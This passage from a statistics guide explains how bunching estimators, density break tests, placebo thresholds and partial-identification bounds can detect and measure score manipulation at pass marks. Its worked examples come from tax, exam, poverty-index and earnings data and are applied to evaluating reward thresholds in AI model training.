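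The test can also miss pressure from people who control their scores only roughly. McCrary calls this partial manipulation and gives the example of a scholarship index that combines exam scores with school grades. Students can raise their index by working harder, but few could place it just above the cutoff, so the density may remain smooth. A noisy grader has a similar effect on a trained model's scores, as the previous section explained.

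Coarse scores cause a more basic problem, because both tests treat the score as continuous. A model that rates answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10 gives no score between 6 and 7, and a line fitted to the bars from 7 to 10 is based on only four points. *Score manipulation, density continuity and intent‐to‐treat effect for regression discontinuity* mentions a test that Frandsen proposed in 2017 for whole-number scores. With a coarse scale, using that test or recording the grader's underlying probabilities, if they are available, would be better than smoothing over ten bars.

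### Kinks and notches

Bunching estimators come from the study of income tax. Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of people's choice sets changes, from notches, where the level changes.

Suppose income up to 20,000 is taxed at 20 per cent. At a kink, only income above 20,000 is taxed at 30 per cent, so a person keeps 0.70 of each additional unit instead of 0.80. At a notch, crossing 20,000 raises the rate on the whole income to 30 per cent. The tax bill jumps from 4,000 to just over 6,000, and a person has to earn about 22,857 to take home as much as someone who earns 20,000. Economists call the range in between strictly dominated, because anyone in it could work less and take home more by earning 20,000.

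These two schedules produce different patterns. At a kink, people who would have earned slightly more than 20,000 stop at 20,000. Those with higher incomes also earn somewhat less because of the higher rate, but they stay above the line. Lu, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting*, show that under the usual assumptions each of them cuts income by the same percentage. The size of the cut depends on the elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in income when the share people keep after tax changes by 1 per cent. If it is 0.25, everyone who would have earned between 20,000 and about 20,680 stops at 20,000, and someone who would have earned 30,000 earns about 29,015. This creates a spike at the kink with no hole beside it. A notch creates a spike at 20,000 and a hole above it, because nobody who understands the schedule and can adjust would choose a dominated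 income.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied a real schedule of this kind in Pakistan, using the records of every personal income tax filer from 2006 to 2008. They found sharp bunching below the notches and missing mass above them, but about 90 per cent of wage earners and between 50 and 80 per cent of the self-employed in the dominated ranges had not moved below the notch. Some taxpayers seem not to have understood the schedule. Kleven and Waseem infer that bunching among wage earners would have been ten times as large if everyone had been able to respond.

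A reform in 2008 then let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks in place of notches. The bunching and missing mass at the old notches disappeared, which is unusually good evidence that the notches had caused them. Any bunching at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance, so a kink can change people's incentives without producing detectable bunching.

Pass-or-fail rewards in AI training, such as the one for medical images described earlier, are notches. A reward that rises with the score up to 70 and then stays flat has a kink at 70. Taxpayers want to be below a notch, but outputs earn more above a pass mark. The hole should therefore be below the pass mark instead of above it, where a small improvement in the score would have brought a large reward.

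### The bunching estimator, step by step

Emmanuel Saez introduced the method in 2010 for kinks in the American tax system. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, developed the version that most later work follows, and Kleven and Waseem extended it to notches. The method estimates the counterfactual distribution from the parts of the observed distribution that the threshold is assumed not to have affected.

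Suppose a model's outputs earn a reward for scoring 70 or more. The analyst first counts the outputs in one-point bins from 60 to 80, with scores of exactly 70 in the first passing bin. Next, the analyst excludes a window around the threshold wide enough to cover all the outputs whose scores moved, in this case bins 68 to 71. The analyst then fits a polynomial, a smooth curve made of powers of the score, to the 17 remaining bins and reads off its values inside the window.

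The regression does both jobs at once. Let Cⱼ be the count in bin j, let xⱼ be the distance of that bin from the threshold, and let q be the highest power in the polynomial. The equation is

Cⱼ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + β₂xⱼ² + … + β_q xⱼ^q + γⱼ + errorⱼ,

where γⱼ is a separate adjustment for each bin in the window and is zero for every other bin. Because each excluded bin has its own adjustment, those bins have no influence on the curve. The fitted counterfactual Ĉⱼ is the polynomial part alone, with the adjustments left out.

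In this example the fitted counterfactual is 100 outputs in each of the four excluded bins.

| Bin | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 60 | 40 | 190 | 110 |
| Fitted counterfactual | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Difference | −40 | −60 | +90 | +10 |

Subtracting gives a missing mass of 100 outputs below the threshold and an excess mass of 100 above it. To compare records of different sizes, analysts divide the excess by the usual height of the distribution:

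normalised excess mass = Σ(Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ) / average Ĉⱼ.

The sum covers the window's bins on the rewarded side, and the average covers the whole window. Here the result is 100/100 = 1, so the surplus is as large as one ordinary bin. The two bins below the threshold should have held 200 outputs but held 100, so half of the near misses moved up. A result of 1 therefore does not mean that every output within one point of passing moved.

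At a kink, Chetty and colleagues sum the difference over the whole window, on both sides of the threshold, because people who cannot set their income exactly end up scattered around it. That sum would be useless at a notch, where the deficit on one side cancels the excess on the other. In the table, the sum is −40 − 60 + 90 + 10 = 0, although 100 outputs have crossed the threshold.

### Making the masses balance

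If the threshold only moves outputs from one side to the other, excess and missing mass should be equal apart from chance. If they differ, the window may be too narrow. Suppose the analyst had excluded only bins 69 and 70, fitted a flat line, and found exactly 100 outputs in every bin outside the original window. The distorted counts in bins 68 and 71 would then pull the line down to 98.4, giving an estimated excess of 91.6 but a missing mass of only 58.4. The two will also differ if a developer deletes failing outputs from the record without replacing them, because this creates missing mass with no matching excess.

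Some analysts choose the outer edge of the window so that the two masses agree. This can be a sensible way to find the edge, but the agreement can then no longer be used to check the result.

Kinks need a different condition because everyone above the kink has moved and the missing people are spread thinly over the whole upper range. Chetty and colleagues raise the fitted counterfactual above the kink until its total matches the number of people in the observed distribution. Lu and colleagues object that when people cut their incomes by the same percentage, the distribution shifts left, and raising the curve does not correct for that shift.

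Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, compares two adjustments using the records of married American taxpayers that Saez had used. With the conventional adjustment, the estimated elasticity falls from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree of the polynomial rises from 7 to 10. With an adjustment that moves people back to where they would have been, the estimate is 0.41 at degree 10 and hardly changes between degrees 5 and 11. This stability favours the second adjustment, though it depends on a particular model of how taxpayers respond.

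Saez's original method assumed that the counterfactual density was a straight line across the range of people who bunch. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) proves that a kink cannot identify the elasticity without some such assumption, and compares Saez's with alternatives. For self-employed married taxpayers, the straight line gives an elasticity of 0.77, while a model that also uses the taxpayers' other characteristics gives 0.55. Assuming only that the density is not too steep gives a lower bound of 0.48. All three figures are consistent with a clear response to the tax, so the disagreement is over its strength. Someone using the method on model outputs should probably also expect to be more certain that scores moved than of how many did.

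The usual standard error comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many artificial datasets. To make each one, the analyst draws at random, with replacement, from the gaps between the observed counts and the fitted curve, then adds the draws to the fitted counts. The spread of the resulting estimates of the excess is the standard error. The World Bank guide notes that tax records are often so large that chance matters little, in which case the bootstrap may partly measure how badly the polynomial fits. The bootstrap does not account for the possibility that the curve fits well outside the window but is wrong inside it, so researchers usually also report results for several windows and polynomial degrees.

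### Choosing between the tools

The bunching estimator suits edits that stop at the threshold, because they leave the rest of the distribution unchanged. It is unsuitable for a retry loop because retrying changes the density at every score, so no part of the data reflects what an unpressured model would have done. A polynomial fitted to these altered counts would give the wrong baseline, and the excess above it would not equal the number of outputs the loop added.

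A break test works well for the retry loop because it only compares the heights of the density on either side of c. It will usually detect edits too, but θ is then hard to interpret. If markers raise papers to exactly 65, the estimated height there depends on the bin width. Halving the width makes the spike look twice as tall, although the excess mass is still 42 papers.

An analyst in a hurry could compare the two bins next to the threshold. Of the 230 outputs in bins 69 and 70 above, 40 failed and 190 passed. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side, the expected number of passes would be 115, with a standard deviation of √230/2, or 7.6. The observed number is 75 higher, so

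z = (190 − 115)/7.6 ≈ 9.9.

A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Cattaneo and colleagues mention a binomial test based on the same idea. It suits small samples because it needs no smoothing.

However, the calculation assumes that the distribution would have been flat across the two bins and that the 230 outputs are independent. The first assumption can produce false positives in large records. If 100,000 scores are drawn from a standard normal distribution, with a threshold at −1 and no reward attached, about 4,360 fall in the 0.2 below the threshold and 5,320 in the 0.2 above, because the curve is rising there. The same test gives z = 9.8. A test that allows for the slope on each side would avoid this error.

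### Many outputs from one prompt

Dependence between observations is a more serious problem for model outputs than for tax returns. An evaluator might draw 50 answers to each of 20 prompts for a total of 1,000 scores, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If the model gives nearly the same answer 50 times and that answer happens to score 70, the histogram will have a spike at 70 that no reward caused. The standard errors of McCrary and of Cattaneo and colleagues assume a random sample of independent observations, so they would be too small here.

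How much too small depends on the number of outputs per prompt, m, and on the correlation r between outputs from the same prompt. For the simple comparison of two bins, with equal numbers of outputs from each prompt, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose the 230 outputs came from 23 prompts, ten from each. If r is 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large and z falls from 9.9 to 5.1. If all ten outputs from a prompt always land on the same side, r is 1 and z is 3.1, the same as for 23 independent outputs. If the 230 outputs came from only five prompts and r was still 1, z would be about 1.5, which is weak evidence.

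Clustering the errors by prompt accounts for the dependence between outputs from the same prompt. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the outputs from each one drawn, rebuilds the histogram and repeats the entire estimate. Resampling individual outputs, or the gaps between the bins and the fitted curve, would ignore this dependence. The method needs a reasonable number of prompts near the threshold, and five would be too few for it to be reliable. An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from one answer to each of 1,000 prompts than from 50 answers to each of 20. Many answers per prompt are better when the evaluator wants to plot the prompts separately, as the pooling example in the previous section required.

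### Fixing the choices in advance

Evaluators of AI systems can often choose which threshold to examine, since one training run may involve a pass mark, a length limit and several safety cut-offs. If an analyst tests 20 thresholds that have no real break, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. Trying different windows, bandwidths and polynomial degrees gives the analyst more chances to find a false break.

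The analyst should write down the threshold and the window before looking at the scores, preferably taking the threshold from the training code. This conflicts with McCrary's advice to choose the bandwidth by eye, which can give a very different bandwidth from the automatic rule. For the House elections, McCrary used 0.02, where the rule would have given 0.13. McCrary asks researchers to report how far they depart from the rule. A stricter compromise is to inspect the scores from half of the prompts, use them to choose the window and bandwidth, and run the test once on the other half.

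### Placebo thresholds

Even a carefully planned test may raise false alarms too often, perhaps because the scores cluster at certain values or there are too few prompts. Analysts can measure this by running the same test at placebo thresholds, scores where no reward or consequence changes. With 40 placebo thresholds and a test at the 5 per cent level, about two should show a break by chance. If eight do, the false-alarm rate for these data is nearer 20 per cent, and the test's stated p-values are too small.

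The placebos then provide a better comparison. If the real threshold were no different from the 40 placebo thresholds, its break would be the largest of the 41 about 2.4 per cent of the time. Neighbouring placebos share some scores, so the 40 placebos provide less information than 40 independent ones would.

Placebo thresholds must be far enough from the real threshold that it doesn't affect the counts being compared. In the worked table, a placebo at 71 would compare the 190 outputs in bin 70 with the 110 in bin 71, giving |z| = 4.6. A placebo at 69 would compare 60 outputs with 40, giving |z| = 2.0. The real threshold at 70 caused both differences, although they look like false alarms.

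Placebo thresholds must also resemble the real threshold in other ways, such as being a round number. Some graders favour round numbers, and the resulting pile-up, called heaping, can produce a spike at 70 even if a score of 70 earns no reward. Placebos at 57 or 83 would not reveal this. The fair comparisons are other multiples of ten, and there are only five of those if scores run from 40 to 90. If the threshold had no effect, the break at 70 would still be the largest of the six one time in six. An evaluator who can choose the pass mark can avoid this problem by setting it at an unremarkable score such as 67, which has many comparable placebos.

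## Why the observed distribution cannot supply its own counterfactual

The bunching estimator fits a curve to the scores outside the window and assumes that the curve also holds inside it. Placebo thresholds can show how well such curves predict scores elsewhere in the record, but nothing in the record shows what the scores inside the real window would have been without the threshold. Economists had used the method for several years before anyone proved how much its estimates depend on this assumption.

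### One spike, many possible responses

Suppose a reward model scores answers on a scale with no upper limit. Training gives one unit of reward for each unit of score up to 3 and half a unit for each unit beyond that, so the reward has a kink at 3. Higher scores also bring penalties, such as one for length, so some improvements beyond 3 no longer increase the reward after penalties. After training, 70 per cent of answers score below 3, 8 per cent score exactly 3, and 22 per cent score above 3. The density is 1 on either side of the kink, so each 0.01 of score there holds 1 per cent of the answers.

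To keep things simple, assume that the kink lowers every score above 3 by the same amount, Δ, except that no score falls past 3. The answers at the kink are then the ones that would have scored between 3 and 3 + Δ if the full rate of reward had continued. If f₀ is the counterfactual density,

0.08 = the area under f₀ from 3 to 3 + Δ.

The same spike gives a Δ of 0.08 if f₀ has height 1 over this stretch. If f₀ has height 2, Δ is 0.04, so the response to the kink is half as large.

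The rest of the histogram doesn't determine Δ, the distance by which the counterfactual scores now above 3 have moved down. An analyst can pick any Δ, move those scores back up by that amount, and spread the 8 per cent over the gap this opens. With a Δ of 0.08, the answers fill the gap at height 1. With a Δ of 0.04, the gap is half as wide and the average height is 2. Putting the kink back into either counterfactual produces exactly the observed scores.

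Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that, for any distribution of incomes with a spike at a single kink in the tax schedule and any positive elasticity, some distribution of people's preferences reproduces those incomes exactly. This distribution of preferences can be as smooth as the distribution of incomes. They plot three smooth distributions of preferences that all lead to the same incomes, with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. More data would measure the spike more precisely but would still leave one equation with two unknowns.

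### Finding a break and measuring a response

The spike does prove some response. If the scores would otherwise have had a continuous density, no single score could account for 8 per cent of them. To detect a response, we therefore need to assume only that the counterfactual distribution is smooth or, if the scores are binned, that it doesn't climb too steeply from one bin to the next.

Measuring the response requires knowing the shape of the counterfactual inside the window. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 70, bins 68 to 71 held 60, 40, 190 and 110 outputs, and a flat counterfactual of 100 per bin implied that 100 outputs had moved. A counterfactual of 95, 90, 110 and 105 also fits reasonably well with the bins outside the window, but implies that 85 moved. One of 105, 110, 95 and 90 implies that 115 moved. The excess mass equals the missing mass in all three cases, so checking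 that they balance doesn't show which counterfactual is right.

A pass mark is a notch, which has one advantage over a kink. Bertanha and colleagues prove that an analyst can measure the size of the response to a notch whatever the shape of the density, as long as everyone responds fully and lands exactly where they intend. The measure is the width of the empty stretch beside the notch. If a program revises every output within 0.2 of the pass mark, it leaves a hole 0.2 wide, however many outputs the hole used to contain. Blomquist and colleagues object that the result depends on a specific model of behaviour and that real incomes generally show no such gap. A hole in model scores will often be only partly empty too, and then the analyst has to estimate how many outputs it once held.

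### Limits on height and slope

One way to make progress is to assume bounds on the height of the hidden density. If f₀ lies between 1 and 2, Δ lies between 0.04 and 0.08. Blomquist and colleagues applied a version of this to Saez's records of married American taxpayers, assuming that the hidden density stays between its heights at the two edges of the window. That assumption holds for any density that only rises or only falls across the window.

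With a window extending 1,000 dollars on either side of the kink, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.144. With 4,000 dollars on either side, the narrowest window that seemed to contain the whole effect of the kink, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.516. For the wider window, Saez's method gives 0.390 and the polynomial method gives 0.454, but they can give single figures only because they assume a shape for the counterfactual distribution.

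Bertanha and colleagues limit the slope instead. Suppose the density has height h on both sides of the kink, the spike holds a share B of the scores, and the hidden density never rises or falls faster than M. The response is smallest if the density climbs at slope M to a peak in the middle of the gap and then falls back, and largest if it dips in the same way:

smallest Δ = 2[√(h² + MB) − h] / M

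largest Δ = 2[h − √(h² − MB)] / M.

With h = 1, B = 0.08 and M = 5, Δ is between 0.073 and 0.090. Δ could be as small as 0.04 only if M were at least 100, since the density would have to rise from 1 to 3 and fall back to 1 within 0.04 of score. Once M reaches 12.5, Δ has no upper limit, because the density could fall to zero inside the gap and stay there for any distance.

No test can show what M should be, because the relevant slope is hidden. Bertanha and colleagues suggest plotting the limits for a range of values of M, up to perhaps twice the steepest slope in the visible part of the distribution. For model scores, the reference model's scores on the same prompts are another guide. If the density of those scores never had a slope above 5, a Δ of 0.04 would require a slope 20 times as steep in the hidden part of the distribution.

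### Log-concavity

Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, suggests a condition that does not require choosing a slope. Let F(s) be the share of counterfactual scores at or below s. The condition is that the logarithms of F(s) and 1 − F(s) are both concave, meaning that each curve lies on or below its tangents. This limits how quickly the density can change. In the example, where 70 per cent of scores lie below the kink, the density there can rise by at most about 1.4 per cent or fall by at most about 3.3 per cent for each 0.01 of score.

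Because a concave curve lies below its tangent, F(3 + x) is at most 0.70e^(x/0.70). F(3 + Δ) must reach 0.78 to account for the spike, so Δ is at least 0.70 ln(0.78/0.70), or 0.076. The same argument for 1 − F gives an upper limit of 0.30 ln(0.30/0.22), or 0.093. Repeating the calculation from the scores above the kink lowers the upper limit to 0.084.

| Assumption about the hidden density | Size of the response, Δ |
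|---|---|
| Continuous, with no other restriction | anything above 0 |
| Slope never above 100 | 0.040 or more |
| Slope never above 10 | 0.068 to 0.111 |
| Slope never above 5 | 0.073 to 0.090 |
| Log-concavity on both sides | 0.076 to 0.084 |
| Flat | 0.080 |

Goff checked the condition against distributions from 27 published bunching papers, about two-thirds of which showed a reference distribution, such as incomes before a reform. The condition usually held. Statistical tests detected violations in a substantial minority of the papers, but the violations were often small and occurred mainly where the variable was not an amount of money. Model scores are not amounts of money either, so it would be unwise to assume the condition holds for them.

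There is some theoretical reason to expect Goff's condition to still hold after ordinary training. The condition holds whenever the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a bell curve. Training on the score with a KL penalty multiplies the density by e^(s/b), which adds a straight line to its logarithm and leaves it concave. Best-of-n selection also keeps the logarithm concave. But this argument applies to one prompt at a time. If the record pools easy and hard prompts, the distribution may have two well-separated peaks and fail the condition.

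Goff also proposes carrying the condition over from a reference distribution. The analyst plots each percentile of one distribution against the same percentile of the other, using only the side of the threshold where the two are comparable. If the points lie close to a straight line, the distributions have nearly the same shape there. The analyst must still assume that the line stays nearly straight through the window. For an AI system, the natural reference distribution is the reference model's scores. A training run that improved hard answers much more than easy ones would bend the line.

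### Densities that fix their own continuation

Song gets a single answer by making a stronger assumption, that the counterfactual density is analytic. A density is analytic if its values on any short stretch determine it everywhere else, as with bell curves and mixtures of bell curves. Under this assumption, knowing the density exactly outside the window would be enough to work it out inside.

Song's generalised polynomial strategy tests trial values of the elasticity. For each value, the analyst uses it to move the incomes above the window back to where they would have been without the kink, fits polynomials to the corrected data, and calculates how many people should have bunched. If that number differs too much from the observed one, the analyst rejects the trial value. The values that are not rejected form the confidence interval.

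On Saez's data, Song considers 0.25 to 0.45 the most credible interval and 0.35 the most likely value, so the estimates of 0.390 and 0.454 both look somewhat high. But the interval depends on the degree of the polynomial. With 94 per cent of the sample, degree 7 gives 0.39 to 0.56 and degree 11 gives 0.25 to 0.44. The intervals agree better when the fit uses only the lower 59 per cent, which suggests that the lower-degree polynomials fit the full range of incomes poorly. With the larger sample, the conventional polynomial method's interval shifts about as much, from 0.32–0.48 at degree 7 to 0.13–0.33 at degree 11.

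The assumption can also fail to help in practice. In the reward model example, suppose the counterfactual density is 1 near the kink, plus a narrow bell-shaped hump centred at 3.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005. A hump containing 4 per cent of answers would make Δ equal to 0.04 but raise the density at the edges of the gap by only about 0.001. The hump is analytic, but it could not be detected from any realistic number of scores outside the gap. Song's theory deals with this by limiting how sharply the density can vary, which brings back a version of the question about M.

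### When an ordinary polynomial is good enough

Saez and Kleven defend the usual methods by arguing that any smooth density is almost straight over a short enough interval. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular, because the length of the interval depends on the elasticity the analyst is trying to estimate.

The argument is no longer circular if the analyst knows from other evidence how far scores could have moved. If the density has equal heights at the edges of a window of width w and is never steeper than M, estimating the hidden mass with a straight line across the window gives an error of at most Mw²/4. With M = 5 and a window 0.04 wide, that is 0.002, which is small compared with a spike of 0.08. With a window 0.4 wide, it is 0.2, which is larger than the spike. A developer who revises near misses could estimate w roughly and independently by measuring how much one revision usually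 changes a score.

It also matters whether the scores outside the window are unaffected. When Song simulated incomes from a density that really was a seventh-degree polynomial, the conventional method still underestimated the elasticity and rejected its true value too often. Song thinks the likely cause is the conventional adjustment for incomes above the kink, which isn't needed for edits that stop at a pass mark.

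An ordinary polynomial should work well when the window is narrow, the spike is large, the outer scores are unaffected, and the underlying density has no peak near the threshold. Similar estimates from polynomials of different degrees are reassuring, but they can't rule out a peak that none of the curves captures.

### Smooth scores and crowded pass marks

These methods are most likely to work when a continuous reward model has scored answers to thousands of varied prompts, because the scores have many decimal places and the peculiarities of individual prompts tend to average out. Strictly speaking, the scores are discrete because a language model's outputs are, but for long answers the gaps between possible scores are probably too small to matter.

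Smoothness is harder to believe if there are few prompts or if the answers are short and repetitive. It can also fail when the score includes a fixed bonus. If correct formatting adds 0.5, the well-formatted answers form their own hump half a point higher, which may fall at the threshold. Coarse scores, such as whole-number marks, are not smooth.

If developers put the pass mark where scores are already dense, the counterfactual may peak inside the window, and the fitted curve can miss that peak because it is fitted only to scores outside the window. Developers have good reason to put the pass mark there, since a model that passes about half the time produces a useful mix of successes and failures to learn from. Yang and colleagues, for example, raised their overlap threshold as the model improved.

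Suppose that without a pass mark, bins 68 to 71 would have held 120, 140, 140 and 120 outputs, and every other bin 100. Revisions then move 60 near misses to bin 70.

| Bin | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual | 120 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| Observed | 100 | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| Naive fit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The naive fit gives an excess mass of 120, twice the true number of moves, and a missing mass of zero, because the crowd of scores around the pass mark has filled in the gap left by the moves. The jump from 100 to 200 at the pass mark is still there, so an analyst could correctly report a break but badly overestimate how many outputs moved.

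Without any revisions, the same cluster of outputs would give a surplus of 60 on each side. An analyst looking for bunching at a kink would add the two sides together and find 120 excess outputs that no reward had produced. Blomquist and colleagues warn that their own limits become implausible when the window may contain a peak, and suggest allowing the hidden density to rise above its height at the window's edges. The analyst must again judge how far above, although a histogram of the reference model's scores might show the peak directly.

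### Borrowing the shape from a comparison group

Lu, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, take the shape of the hidden density from people who do not face the threshold. They study a Chinese health insurance programme that reimbursed part of patients' outpatient spending up to an annual cap, which was 600 yuan in 2011 and 800 yuan in 2012. A parallel programme for urban employees had much higher caps, so its members had no special reason to stop at either figure.

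The two groups may differ in the level and slope of their densities, which Lu and colleagues estimate from spending below the cap. They assume the rest of the shape is the same, which would be wrong if the capped group had a bump of its own just above the cap. They can test two consequences of this assumption. After adjusting for level and slope, the difference between the groups should be flat below the cap, and the method should find nothing at thresholds that don't apply.

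Lu and colleagues estimate that the patient at the margin of bunching cut eligible spending by 174 yuan, or about 18 per cent. They estimate a response of 1 yuan at 600 yuan in 2012, after the cap had moved to 800. If people tended to spend about 600 yuan regardless of the cap, the method should have found a larger response there.

The comparison group also lets researchers estimate effects on variables other than the one that bunches. Patients who would have spent well beyond the cap made 6.7 outpatient visits a year instead of 15.7. For an AI system, researchers could similarly compare answers that faced a threshold with answers that didn't, to estimate how pressure on the score affected answer quality as judged by human experts.

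Moving the threshold can serve the same purpose as a comparison group. The 2017 working paper by Blomquist and colleagues shows that several tax schedules can identify the elasticity without restricting the distribution of preferences, if that distribution stays the same across schedules. A model trained further between two pass marks may not meet this condition, since its answers could have improved.

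Developers may also already have a comparison group in prompts that use the same reward model but have a different pass mark, or none. But one set of weights produces all the answers, whereas the Chinese employees and residents were different people. If a pass mark on coding questions teaches a model to write longer answers, its answers to history questions may get longer too, and the comparison group is no longer free of the pressure. Developers can avoid this spillover by running the system a second time without the threshold.

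### When few scores reach the threshold

A small kink shortens the stretch over which the density is hidden, which ought to make the shape less important. It also moves fewer scores. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, works out how these effects combine. Let d be the size of the kink (the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates of reward), N the number of scores, and g the share that would sit exactly at the threshold even without a kink. If the counterfactual density has a limited slope, then for small kinks the best achievable worst-case error in the elasticity is, apart from constant factors and an overall ceiling,

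√[(g + d) / (N d²)] + d.

The square-root term is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. The final d term comes from the hidden density and stays the same size however many scores there are. Huang proves this by constructing two counterfactuals with different elasticities and identical observed distributions. Estimating the density's height from scores just below the threshold also adds error, but in this model that error doesn't slow the overall rate because it is multiplied by the short distance that scores move.

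If g is zero, the best balance comes from a kink of size roughly N^(−1/3), and the error falls at the same rate. Halving the error takes about eight times as many scores, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. It also requires a smaller kink, so a developer who only collects more scores under the same reward will eventually stop gaining precision.

Huang also shows that the usual 95 per cent confidence interval can fail badly when bunching is rare. In simulations where about 25 scores were expected to bunch, the interval contained the true elasticity about 94 per cent of the time. This fell to about 86 per cent with two expected, and to about 18 per cent with an average of 0.2. The main reason is that when no scores land on the threshold, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. When two are expected, this happens with probability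 e⁻², or 13.5 per cent.

Huang's alternative interval avoids dividing by such estimates and allows for the hidden slope. It contained the true elasticity at least 99.5 per cent of the time in the main simulations, but it was often too wide to be useful. With 1,000 scores and two expected to bunch, it covered on average 1.87 of the 1.9 units of elasticity considered. Even with 5,000 scores and 179 expected to bunch, it was 0.69 wide, for a true elasticity of 0.6.

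A tall spike doesn't guarantee a precise answer either. In one simulation, 10 per cent of the scores sat at the threshold regardless of the reward, as they might with a grader that favours a certain number. Of about 502 scores expected there, the kink accounted for only two, and the interval again covered nearly the whole range. Huang assumed the 10 per cent was known, but an evaluator would have to estimate it from scores that no reward had affected, which would add uncertainty.

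The theorems cover kinks where scores land exactly on the threshold, everyone has the same elasticity, and the analyst sets the limit on the slope in advance. They do not cover pass marks. The evidence on performance comes only from simulations. Huang used OpenAI's Codex to help construct and check the proofs, so they would benefit from independent checking. The formula also treats the N scores as independent, but scores for answers to the same prompt usually are not.

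## Evidence from exam marks, company accounts and published p-values

Researchers can check an estimated counterfactual if the pressure is later removed and the records continue, as happened with Pakistan's tax notches and New York State's high school exams.

### New York's exam marks

Marks on the Regents exams run from 0 to 100. In the early 2000s, a basic diploma required 55 in each of five core subjects and a more prestigious one required 65. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. Dee and colleagues used records of 1,629,910 core exams that 514,632 New York City students took from 2003–04 to 2009–10.

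The researchers accounted for some innocent explanations before fitting a curve. They kept only each student's first attempt at a subject, so retakes could not add to the bunching. They also collected the charts that convert raw scores into marks. On one science exam, two different raw scores both became 77, and 1,820 papers had that mark, compared with 915 at 76 and 917 at 78. The researchers divided the count at each such mark by the number of raw scores that converted to it. Students could not aim for exactly 65, because only graders had the charts.

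They also used the marking rules to set the window. Schools had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, so the window for the pass mark of 65 starts at 60. In those subjects it usually ends at 65, since a grader could give just enough partial credit to reach the pass mark. In English and social studies, one more raw point on an essay typically added four marks, turning a 63 into a 67, so the window extends to 67, 68 or 69.

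The counterfactual was a sixth-degree polynomial, fitted separately for each exam and date. By this estimate, teachers inflated 5.7 per cent of all core exams, and about 44 per cent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The excess and missing masses were similar, but the previous section showed that they can also match when the counterfactual is wrong.

Changes to the marking rules provide a stronger check. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers at central sites, and the manipulation disappeared. If the peak at 65 were a natural one that the polynomial failed to fit, it should have remained after both changes.

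The 2011 result also helps explain how the pile formed. Re-marking only the failures gives them a second chance that passing papers don't get, much like the retry loop described earlier. Even an honest second marker would therefore produce a surplus of passes.

Dee and colleagues also used the reforms to estimate that an inflated mark raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. They think some students whose marks were raised past a cutoff missed the grounding they needed for harder courses.

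The method's main weakness is that it counts only manipulation that changes abruptly at the pass mark. If teachers were generous all along the scale, the whole distribution would shift smoothly, and the researchers could not separate their generosity from students' ability.

Luu describes a similar pattern in Poland, where students need at least 30 per cent in every subject of the final school exam. Between 2010 and 2013, unusually few papers in the Polish language exam scored just below 30 and unusually many scored 30 or slightly more. The maths exam had no such break. An anonymous commenter whom Luu quotes says that graders look for a missing point in failing papers, and that finding one is easy in an essay but nearly impossible in maths. This is one person's account, but it fits the results from New York, where manipulation was somewhat lower in maths and science.

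### Colombia's poverty index

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families on a poverty index from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, so the reward here is for scoring low. Municipal officials ran the interviews, and software from the central government calculated the scores from the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003.

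The cut-off existed from the beginning, but the break at 47 emerged only after municipal officials learned the scoring formula, some time after July 1997. The earlier records therefore show roughly what the distribution looked like when nobody could aim at the cut-off.

Camacho and Conover also calculated the index from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nobody had a reason to manipulate their answers, and the scores ran smoothly through 47, which makes an economic explanation unlikely. However, the surveys were much smaller. The 1997 survey covered about 9,000 urban households, or 90 for each point of the index if they were spread evenly, so a modest break might not have shown up.

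For further evidence, the researchers looked for municipalities where a large share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 per cent scored below 47, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the answers, most matched the recorded ones. Whoever was cheating had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score, so an audit that only checked the arithmetic would have found little wrong.

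Before 1997, many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held more interviews around elections. This pressure increased the number of scores without creating a break at 47, so a density test on the early records would not have detected it.

The histogram doesn't show who manipulated the scores, since families could have hidden possessions and interviewers could have altered forms. Camacho and Conover suspect local politicians, because the break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. It also seemed smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers. These correlations between places are weaker evidence than the timing of the break.

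### The gap below zero in company earnings

No reform has stopped investors from caring whether a company made a profit or a loss. Accounting researchers have therefore had to rely much more on the shape of the distribution of reported earnings, and they disagree about how to interpret it.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, divided American companies' annual earnings by their market value at the start of the year. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44 per cent of companies facing a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit instead.

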